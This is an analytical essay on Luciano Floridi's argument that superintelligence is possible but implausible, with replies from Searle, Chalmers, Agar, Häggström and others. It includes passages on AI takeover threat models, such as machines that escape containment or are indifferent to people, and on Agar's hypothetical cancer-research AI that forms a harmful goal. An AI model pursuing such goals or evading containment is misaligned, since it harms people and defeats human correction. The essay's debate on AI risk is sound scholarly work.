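# Floridi's "Should we be afraid of AI?": Singularitarians, AItheists and the risk of superintelligence

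## How the essay came about and whom its two camps describe

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi published the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* in the online magazine Aeon on 9 May 2016, when he was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford. He argues that machines with minds of their own, like those in films, are logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that people should stop worrying about them. He says the harms that deserve attention come from people who misuse ordinary, unintelligent technology. Floridi sorts the debate into two "churches": Singularitarians, who expect superintelligent machines and fear them, and AItheists, who hold that computers can never think and that there is nothing to discuss. He thinks both are wrong and places himself in what he calls the boring middle.

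### The warnings Floridi was answering

Floridi traces the fear of superintelligence to the 1960s and the work of Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

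Good's 1965 paper is an odd choice as the origin of a fear, because Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine, though with a caveat. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. The worry is also older than his paper. Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

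Recent warnings about AI provoked Floridi to write the essay, and he quotes three of them at length. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), a later expansion of the essay, cites press reports that date them. In October 2014 Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, asked for regulatory oversight and compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit, said he expected machines to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, and to become strong enough to be a concern a few decades later.

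The book behind the headlines was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI, a research institute that itself works on the risks of advanced AI, credits Bostrom with starting the public debate and complains that commentators were reacting to Musk without looking into his source.

### From a book review to the essay

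A critical review drew Floridi into this debate. On 9 October 2014, about two weeks before Musk spoke of the demon, The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", in which the Berkeley philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book together with Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution*. Searle attacked both with an argument he had been making since 1980.

That argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book for handling them. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass others back. As Searle tells it, the rule book is the program, the people who wrote it are the programmers, and the man is the computer. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. If someone asks for his favourite colour, he can hand back symbols that mean blue without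 understanding the question or his answer. He has mastered the syntax, meaning the shapes of the symbols and the rules for combining them, but has none of the semantics, which is what the symbols mean. A computer running a program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as a conclusive proof that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future.

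The man in the room works much like a Turing machine, the mathematical model of computation that both Searle and Floridi rely on. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines each step. It can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained digital computers by comparing them with a human clerk who has unlimited paper and must follow a book of rules exactly, and Searle in effect asked what that clerk understands.

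In his review of the two books, Searle argued that the machines Bostrom describes would have no beliefs, desires or motivations, so the prospect of their rising up to kill people on their own was "not a real danger". Ned O'Gorman summarises Searle's objection to Floridi in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks of them, but Searle held that information in a computer, like money and marriage, exists only because of people's attitudes. If Searle is right, the world cannot be fundamentally informational.

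Floridi (2014), in *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". In the letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer, Floridi denied believing in any unrealistic artificial intelligence and said that only our conceptualization of the world is informational, not the world in itself. He also rejected Searle's division of things into the objective and the observer-relative. He argued that whether something counts as food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, and that a train timetable likewise carries information only for the right kind of receiver. Searle quoted the book in reply ("what is real is informational and what is informational is real") and argued that every conceptualization is informational, so Floridi's claim was either false or trivial.

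Searle seems to have had the stronger argument on metaphysics, although the sentence he quoted includes a qualifier about interpreting reality informationally that fits Floridi's defence. Floridi had credited Turing with a revolution in human self-understanding, and Searle replied that he found nothing in Turing even remotely like Floridi's views. That reply was too hasty, because Turing's 1951 remark about a humbled species is at least remotely like them. The two men did not disagree about whether machines think. Floridi wrote in his letter that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing problem is what their surroundings enable them to achieve.

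Floridi introduced the two churches, Singularitarians and AItheists, a few months later in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in the American Philosophical Association's spring 2015 newsletter on philosophy and computers. The title plays on HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but H.A.L. here stands for "Humanity At Large". Floridi names Gates, Hawking and Musk as recent converts to Singularitarianism. The AItheist he names is Searle, who he says will "crucify you together with all the other Singularitarians" if you try to explain the sensible view to him. Searle's review had criticized Floridi alongside Bostrom, and Floridi now placed Bostrom's admirers on one side, Searle on the other and himself between them. The AItheist church seems to be a product of that review.

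Floridi then drops the churches for a while. *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016), a Financial Times column of 25 January, argues only against believers: Musk, Hawking and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Its reasoning is very close to Searle's. It argues that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and quiz-playing computer Watson are versions of the Turing machine, which has no understanding, no consciousness and less intelligence than a mouse. According to the column, existing technology is no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon.

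Most of the Aeon essay comes from these two texts. The newsletter supplied the complaint that philosophers love dichotomies, the list of film robots, both churches and much of the wording about them. The column supplied the closing line from Churchill, about buildings that shape their builders, and the image of the tree and the moon, which Futurist Gerd's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi* quotes from the Aeon version. Floridi added Good's passage and a new opening image of a dark room in which people fear monsters when they could switch on the light and avoid the furniture. He also added some theory about the limits of computation, five recommendations for the design of AI, and the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours in March 2016. His tone softened a little, from calling any concern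 about superintelligence "laughable" in 2015 to saying in 2016 that people should not lose sleep over it.

Floridi and Searle continued their argument after the essay. They discussed AI at a conference on 20–21 October 2016, and Floridi circulated the recording in *A discussion about AI between John Searle and Luciano Floridi*. Searle told the newspaper Ny Tid that he gives talks to Google employees and tells them they are talking nonsense. That same month, Pietarinen (2016) defended Searle's review against a critic in *What your computer still can't know*. Searle died in September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025).

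### Who belongs to which church

Floridi attributes three dogmas to the Singularitarians, and New Savanna's *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017) reproduces them from the Aeon essay. The first is that some form of artificial ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, a turning point known as the technological singularity. The second is that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by such an intelligence. The third is that people now alive have a primary responsibility to ensure that the singularity either never happens or turns out benign. Floridi argues that none of this follows from the mere possibility of such a machine.

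Kurzweil fits the description well, since he expected machines to pass the Turing test around 2029 and the singularity to come in the mid-2040s. Bostrom, whose book started the argument, fits it less well. MIRI points out that AI experts in a 2013 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, and that Bostrom thought these estimates put too little probability on later dates.

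A bigger problem with Floridi's definition of Singularitarians is that someone can hold all three of their dogmas without believing in "true AI". He introduces them as believers in true AI, and his examples of it are HAL, the android Data from *Star Trek* and Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, all characters who think and understand. The dogmas don't mention thinking or understanding. A machine that outperformed people at planning and science could dominate them whether or not it understood anything, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine is conscious.

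The AItheists, as Floridi describes them, argue that what is called AI is just computers, and that every computer is a Turing machine. A Turing machine is only a "syntactic engine", meaning that it handles symbols by shape and rule, and they hold that nothing that works this way can think, know or be conscious. In the newsletter version, Floridi also has them conclude that since there is no AI, it causes no problems, and everyone can relax and enjoy the gadgets.

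The first four links are a fair summary of the Chinese room argument, but the last is not Searle's. In the review he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight, which is a reason to worry. O'Gorman reports that Searle also allowed that people might someday build an artificial mind, a machine that duplicates the brain's causal powers, including consciousness, much as an artificial heart duplicates the pumping of a real one. Searle denied that a program alone could do this. In the 2022 version Floridi adds other names, including Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. He also credits Dreyfus, with an "I believe", for the line about the tree and the moon.

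### Why Floridi rejects AItheism

Floridi accepts nearly all of this reasoning. He writes in the newsletter that he agrees with much of Searle's AItheism, and in Aeon he says bluntly, "No conscious, intelligent entity is going to emerge from a Turing Machine." By 2022 he had softened this to saying that nobody seems able to explain how one might. But he rejects the step from "computers do not think" to "computers do not matter". He argues that people irritated by singularity talk come to regard computers as electric typewriters, unworthy of a philosopher's time, and so miss how unthinking machines have already changed privacy, friendship, law, science and war.

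Floridi calls this change the fourth revolution, an idea he had outlined in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy* (2009), well before the book. Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the animal kingdom and Freud from the centre of a fully rational mind. After Turing, people are no longer at the centre of the infosphere, Floridi's word for the whole environment of information and the agents that process it. They share it with artefacts that are "no cleverer than a toaster" but still outperform people. For example, people thought they were smart because they could play chess, but a phone can now beat a chess master.

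Floridi argues that unintelligent machines do so well because people have rebuilt the world around them. The Financial Times column gives the example of industrial robots. Engineers construct an artificial environment in which a robot building a car cannot easily fail, rather than sending it out into the world. In the newsletter he extends this to society at large and calls it enveloping. While philosophers speculated about true AI, people wrapped the world in devices, applications and data until it suited machines that understand nothing. In such a world, stored data and algorithms outperform intelligence at landing an aircraft or finding the fastest way home. He likens the difference between a person and a computer doing the same task to the difference between a person and a dishwasher washing the same plates. Floridi later developed this into a general thesis about agency without intelligence.

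Floridi's idea that success at a task requires no mind explains why a machine's lack of understanding is no reason for complacency. But the same idea also weakens his case against superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants Searle, for the sake of argument, that computers have no real desires, and calls what they have instead "z-desires", with z for zombie. A chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself can acquire a z-desire to double its rooks on the c-file, and act on it, although no programmer told it to. A far more capable machine could acquire a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way, and it would be just as dangerous as if the desire were real. Häggström is objecting to Searle, but his argument relies on Floridi's own premise. Floridi therefore cannot dismiss superintelligence merely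 because computers do not think. He needs a separate reason to expect their abilities to stay limited.

### The boring middle

Floridi maintains against the AItheists that true AI is not logically impossible, and against the Singularitarians that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand their own brains so poorly. He then tries to set the dispute aside by quoting Turing, who wrote in his 1950 paper that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

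Turing did write that the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he had already replaced it with the question of whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Financial Times column misstates this as a requirement that the judge fail to tell them apart 70 per cent of the time, which is a much harder test. Right after calling the original question meaningless, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He dropped the question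 because he thought a better one was available and that machines would do well on it, so his remark gives little support to someone who finds intelligent machines utterly implausible.

A few sentences after calling the question meaningless, Floridi answers it by saying that machines are not conscious, not intelligent and not able to know things as people do. If the question has no meaning, neither does his answer, and it is unclear what he is calling implausible. In the 2022 version he partly resolves this by writing that if someone defines thinking as doing more and more things better by processing more data, "then we are having a linguistic debate". That is a reasonable point about the word "thinking", but it leaves open how many things machines will come to do better than people, which is what Good's definition was about.

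## The argument that superintelligence is possible but implausible, and the replies

Floridi gives six short arguments for calling superintelligence possible but "utterly implausible". Five date from the 2015 newsletter paper, and the sixth, about the Tay chatbot, first appears in Aeon. In the first four, he tries to show that reasons given by Singularitarians prove too little. The other two are his own reasons for doubt.

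The 2016 replies that name Floridi answer his earlier texts, not the Aeon essay. *Academic Papers*, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala's publication list, includes a "Response to Floridi on Dangers from AI" in the newsletter that had carried Floridi's 2015 paper. A short companion note, *The Unavoidable Charm of the Superintelligence and Its Risk* (2016), appeared in the same issue. A hostile column in The Next Web, *Just because robots can't enslave us today…* (2016), answered his Financial Times piece a week later. The better replies come from writers who had other sceptics in mind.

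### The Four Horsemen and the butterfly

Singularitarians sometimes claim only that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but replies that people would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. A claim of this form can be true without giving any reason to expect that its condition will be met. Floridi used the same comparison in the Financial Times against Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race.

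The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a more sympathetic reader of Bostrom, found the same gap. His *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) separates two claims that he thinks Bostrom conflates. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of exterminating humanity. The second is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence with that goal. Agar argues that Bostrom's thought experiments, in which a machine outwits every attempt to contain it, support only the second claim, and that only the first would justify delaying research.

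So Floridi has found a real gap, but the comparison with the Four Horsemen doesn't show that nobody can fill it. Companies are trying to develop AI, while none is trying to create the Horsemen. Floridi remarks in the newsletter that Google had been buying AI firms "as if there were no tomorrow". This spending doesn't prove that superintelligence will arrive, but it does make its arrival an engineering question that evidence can help answer. Floridi also needs the chance of arrival to be very small, because he grants that trouble would follow.

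Floridi's second argument is that when Singularitarians say superintelligence could develop, they state a mere logical possibility, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams" of being human, which is only logically possible. In the same sense, an unknown relative could just have died and left you $10 million.

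This argument works well against the columnist at The Next Web, who says that the fact that something hasn't happened yet "doesn't rule out the chance that it ...", which is equally true of the inheritance. The columnist also appeals to the authority of Musk, Hawking, Gates and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and to "unknown unknowns", which cannot show that anything is likely.

But Floridi's two examples lie at opposite ends of a long scale, and he needs a reason for putting superintelligence at the butterfly's end. The size of the risk depends heavily on this placement. Suppose the chance that superintelligence arrives is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000. If the chance of arrival is instead one in a million, the same 10% makes the overall chance 1 in 10 million, which is ten thousand times smaller. Superintelligence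 is "possible" in both cases. Floridi gives no number, so it is hard to tell how small a chance he means by "utterly implausible".

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Some believers had offered more than bare possibility, years before Floridi wrote. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article of his, restates an argument with three premises:

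1. There will be AI, meaning machines at the human level, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, meaning machines above the human level.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, meaning machines as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means roughly within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors.

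He supports the first premise in two ways. The brain is a physical system, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it by copying its workings in a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced intelligence once, so an artificial version of the process might do so again. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve on to produce more intelligent systems. The third premise relies on a "proportionality thesis", roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The full argument restates Good's intelligence explosion and makes its assumptions explicit.

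Chalmers wanted anyone who denied the conclusion to say which premise was false. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the argument in detail. Floridi never says which premise he rejects, though his claim that nobody knows how to begin building true AI suggests he rejects the first.

Floridi and Chalmers are closer on timing than their tone suggests. Chalmers grants that the distance between existing AI and human-level AI may cast doubt on arrival within years, and perhaps within decades. He defends only "within centuries". Floridi's Singularitarians hold that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, a stronger claim that Chalmers's argument does not establish. But his argument does give reasons to expect superintelligence, and nobody has reasons of that kind to expect the butterfly. Chalmers also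 thinks that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now.

### Parking a car and climbing a tree

Floridi's third complaint is that Singularitarians mix faith with facts. In the version that Futurist Gerd quotes from Aeon, they start with real problems, such as job losses and drones gone awry, then jump to worrying that their next Honda Civic will have a mind of its own. Floridi asks how a nasty ultraintelligence could evolve by itself from the skills needed to park in a tight spot. He compares this to trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, a journey that ends at the treetop.

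Floridi is right that a car's skill at parking does not turn by itself into other skills, but Singularitarians need not think that it does. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is good at designing machines, and people would be working hard to build one. With the tree analogy, Floridi also assumes the point in dispute. He does not say where the methods of computer science stop, or how one would recognise their limit as easily as the top of a tree.

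Agar has a better test for telling plausible technologies from merely possible ones, which is whether we can rationally expect the remaining problems to be solved. In 2015 the best electric car, a Tesla, could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. If nobody could yet make a battery good for 600, people could still expect one, because designers mostly had to keep doing what they were already doing. Fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous may break no law of physics, but no existing trend leads to a time machine, so we have no reason to expect one and it would be odd to start preparing for the dinosaur's arrival.

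This adds a criterion to Floridi's distinction between the possible and the plausible. Agar applies the criterion to the problem of controlling AI, but one can also ask whether human-level AI is more like the battery or the dinosaur. Agar is sceptical about the danger, but he sides with Bostrom against Floridi in finding it "reasonable to suppose" that research will eventually produce an artificial general intelligence, a machine capable of any intellectual task that people perform.

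The image of a Honda with a mind of its own also misdescribes what many believers fear. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, written for a London think tank that studies the singularity, Amnon Eden (2016) writes that critics "often attack the plot of films". Eden does not name Floridi, but the complaint fits his essay, which opens with machines that "behave like Terminator" and enslave humanity. According to Eden, nearly all serious accounts reject the robot uprising and worry instead that machines would be indifferent to us. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it, and people building a motorway will destroy an anthill without hating ants.

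The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar reply to another sceptic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) write that the risk comes from deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with effects that may be impossible to predict or undo. It need not involve "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The same correction recurs in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today*, a list by Luke Muehlhauser (2015), a former director of MIRI, who tags several of the replies "malevolence confusion". These replies don't make superintelligence more likely to arrive, but they do mean that ridiculing the idea of cars with minds fails to address the risk they describe.

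### Giant turkeys and the S-curve

Floridi writes that when everything else fails, Singularitarians turn to mathematics, and especially to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so that computing power keeps getting cheaper. He answers with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 in 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth of just under 1% a year does lead to those sizes, but the trend will obviously stop first, because much natural growth follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid or logistic curve), which looks exponential at the start and then flattens towards a ceiling.

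This is a fair criticism of The Next Web, whose columnist appeals to "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" a week after Floridi had questioned it. Moore's Law is an empirical trend, and no empirical trend is bound to continue. But people who expect a trend to break can be wrong too. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction from 2016, points out that the prediction of ten billion transistors on a chip by 2015 once seemed absurd but came true. It concludes only that exponential trends sometimes hold even when they look impossible.

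The main difficulty with the S-curve is that its early part gives almost no clue to how high its ceiling is. For example, two logistic curves can both start at 1 with a growth rate of 1 but have ceilings of 100 and 10,000. The value of each curve at time t is K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−t)), where K is its ceiling.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 146.3 |
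| 10 | 99.6 | 6,878 |

At time 1 the curves differ by less than 2%, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference. By time 10 the first has almost stopped growing and the second is about 69 times as high. Somebody at time 1 who says that growth will level off is right about both curves, but still doesn't know whether it will level off at 100 or at 10,000. We know from biology where a turkey's growth levels off, but for machines Floridi mentions only that components can shrink so far before they melt. That limits one way of making computers faster, but doesn't establish how intelligent a program can be. Human brains exist, so physical systems can be at least as intelligent as humans, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were exactly the limit.

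The computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's commentators, made a sharper version of the objection. Each generation of machines might improve on the last by a smaller amount. If the gains are a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, they never add up to more than 1. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case because they require every generation to improve on the one before by at least some fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid but does not show that real machines would keep making gains of that size, and Chalmers accepts that a critic may question the premise. An S-curve therefore remains a serious objection to the third premise, the step from somewhat superhuman machines to vastly superhuman ones. It is a much weaker objection to the first premise, which rests on brains and evolution rather than a growth trend.

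### What nobody knows about building minds

In his fifth argument, Floridi seems only to state the fact that nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI and that people barely understand their own brains. But this argument is the most important of the six, because it is his only general reason for thinking that superintelligence is possible but implausible.

Chalmers had already answered a version of this argument. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, held that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers doubts this because engineers could copy a brain by brute force with little theory of how it produces thought, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route very different from the human one, which would make understanding the brain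 unnecessary.

These routes have problems too. An emulation still requires very detailed knowledge of cells and their connections. Chalmers guesses that scientists will simulate individual neurons very well by the end of this century, then allows another century for any remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

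Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who both take superintelligence seriously, object to the evolutionary argument. Evolution may have produced intelligence on very few planets, but anyone able to ask how easily intelligence evolves would still be living on one of them. Evolution's success here is therefore weaker evidence that the process is easy to repeat than it first appears. Chalmers finds these worries serious enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument.

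Even so, ignorance is a poor basis for Floridi's confidence. If people do not know what intelligence requires, they do not know how far away superintelligence is. That supports a wide range of possible dates, not a verdict as firm as "utterly implausible". Floridi also warns against trusting expert predictions. His favourite example of a failed one is from Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse the following year. But Metcalfe had underestimated a technology, so his mistake is at least as much a warning to sceptics as to believers.

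In Aeon, Floridi also appeals to undecidable problems, for which no algorithm can always give a correct yes-or-no answer. The best-known is determining, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop running. This limit on computation supports his argument only if people can exceed it or superintelligence would have to. Chalmers made this point against Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that a Turing machine could never create anything beyond its own computational class. If human minds also fall within that class, it already contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top. A machine could then be far more capable than any person and still be unable to solve undecidable problems.

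### Tay and AlphaGo

Floridi's last piece of evidence is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he says it worked "no better than kitchen paper", soaking up whatever nasty messages people sent it. He adds, "This is the state of AI today." In the 2022 rewrite, *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he extends this judgment to "any realistically foreseeable future".

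In the same month, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the best Go program in 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old child who had given it a handicap of 11 stones, and as late as September 2015, six months before AlphaGo's win, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game.

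Neither program was representative of AI in 2016. AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, and the FAQ concedes that no AI of the time could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. But Floridi was making a claim about the future, so the speed of change matters more than the worst product on the market. The history of computer Go shows that a field can look hopeless for decades and then move very quickly from weak to superhuman. Poor performance today is therefore weak evidence about performance ten years from now, although one example from a game with fixed rules cannot show that general intelligence will arrive in the same way.

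Floridi had relied on evidence of this sort before. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program did. In the Financial Times he used one illogical answer from a Loebner contestant to support his conclusion that anxieties about superintelligent machines are "scientifically unjustified". The Next Web reasonably objected that one bad answer is very little data and that the program had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. A high mark in such a contest doesn't prove much either, and Floridi, who once served as a judge, thought that the human questioners often did badly too. The bet was safe, but it covered three years, and most of the people he was criticising were thinking about the coming decades.

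### Agar's more careful scepticism

Tay fits Agar's argument better than Floridi's. Agar accepts that general AI will probably come and that a hostile superintelligence would be nearly unstoppable. But he thinks one is unlikely to develop, because he expects machines to gradually acquire agency, by which he means the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out.

Agar starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for computers, and vice versa. IBM's Watson could give "Christchurch" as the answer to a clue about New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such systems clumsy agents. He argues that the first machines with goals of their own will be clumsy too, so people will notice when those goals are bad and correct them before the machines become competent. He imagines a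 cancer-research computer that forms the goal of giving people cancer. To succeed, it would need to know much more than the causes of cancer, including how people would react if a computer suddenly advised them to smoke and use sunbeds. Agar compares correcting a machine's goals to bringing up a child, with the advantage that programmers can rewrite the offending code. He also expects many artificial agents to develop side by side and to restrain any that turn out badly.

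Microsoft's response to Tay followed this pattern. The chatbot misbehaved in public, and the company took it offline after 16 hours. But the case also shows a weakness in Agar's plan. Tay had learned its behaviour from the messages it received, so a programmer could not fix it by rewriting a single offending line. Agar's argument also depends on machines staying clumsy long enough, and making enough visible mistakes, for people to learn from them. That stage could be short if machines gained agency as abruptly as they gained skill at Go.

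Agar concludes that continuing AI research raises the risk that AI will cause human extinction "from zero to low", and that the expected benefits justify accepting this risk, much as a healthy person accepts a small risk of a heart attack when going for a run. He gives no number either, and a runner risks only one life, not everyone's. But he says his optimism depends on machines becoming capable gradually and on people catching the machines' mistakes in time, and a critic can check whether both are happening.

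## Floridi's later position and the progress of AI, 2018 to 2026

### The aubergine bet and the Turing test

Floridi took the deadline for his aubergine bet from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who said on 16 July 2013 that many people in AI thought a computer would pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi wondered in print whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would accept the bet and stake a food they disliked. He was right that no program would win by then.

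Floridi was bolder in his 2022 rewrite of the essay, writing that current and foreseeable technologies "have the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero". To people who expect that intelligence to grow slowly, he replied that adding zeros only ever gives zero. But those people think current technologies already have a little intelligence. He also criticized experts who say that true AI is not possible "yet". He argued that if a Terminator were merely not possible yet, people should panic immediately, and that the right answer was "not now, not never". In the same rewrite, he loosened the first Singularitarian dogma to cover anyone who finds ultraintelligence likely "or at least not impossible". Floridi himself says that it is not impossible, so this wording comes close to making him a Singularitarian.

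In the rewrite, Floridi used the Turing test to check "whether AI is getting any closer". He argued that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, just as passing a driving test is necessary but not sufficient for being a safe driver. He called the test a very low bar, but said that no AI had ever cleared it and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s.

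Three years later, programs passed a version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges were students and paid online participants. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, reached 56%, close to chance. Without the persona, both models fell below 40%. Judges picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, without a persona, 21% of the time.

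Judges correctly told GPT-4.5, using its persona, from a human 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's prediction. Floridi used to complain that interrogators ask useless questions, and some of these judges may have done so too, but they usually caught ELIZA. Five minutes with a non-expert is still an easy test, and Floridi can consistently say that passing it proves nothing about intelligence. But he can no longer cite AI's failure to pass. By his own measure AI had got closer, and it had done so four years before 2029, the date he had teased Kurzweil about because it falls just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday.

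### Agency without intelligence

Floridi had prepared for this result. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, begins his account of such models with the old ideas that every text is already in the dictionary, every word in the alphabet and every letter in digital code, and that only the arrangement makes the difference. Rovira (2023), in *AI, agency and intelligence; Weizenbaum's secretary*, quotes the abstract, where Floridi says that readers often cannot tell the models' output from a person's, although the models have no intelligence and understand nothing. Within about a year Floridi had gone from saying that no program could pass for human to saying that programs' writing often does, but he still concluded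 that they have no intelligence.

His explanation is that the models "do statistically" what "we do semantically", a line quoted in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (Carrigan, 2023). The models process the form of a text, not its meaning. Floridi thought their mistakes showed this. When the models fail, they fail catastrophically, inventing references, missing trivial inferences and struggling with simple mathematics.

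Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency in 2004. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists them as interactivity (the system and its surroundings affect each other), autonomy (it works without direct outside control) and adaptability (it learns from what happens and adjusts). Floridi also discussed them in an interview with Vilaça and Karasinski (2024), *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*. A river changes its valley but learns nothing from doing so and cannot change its own rules. A person meets all three conditions by using a mind. AI falls between the two, in a middle ground that he thinks is new in history, because until recently anything that succeeded at a task needed at least the intelligence of a cat catching a mouse.

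Floridi's argument rests mainly on two analogies. In the first, a guest who finds clean plates cannot tell whether Floridi or his dishwasher washed them, but that does not make the two alike. In a 2025 interview in the magazine Public Seminar, he added a jigsaw of a million pieces that shows Raphael's *School of Athens*. A person and a machine sit on opposite sides of a transparent screen while the machine assembles the puzzle. The person sees faces, a book and the sky coming together, and can hardly resist thinking that the machine knows what it is depicting. But every piece is white on the machine's side, and it has matched the shapes through millions of small steps without ever seeing the picture.

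Both analogies show that a good result does not prove understanding, but neither shows that understanding is absent. We know that a dishwasher has none because we know how it works, and in the other analogy Floridi stipulates that the pieces are white. Whether a large language model also lacks understanding is in dispute, and Floridi answers by appealing to Searle's claim that a computer handles symbols and not meanings.

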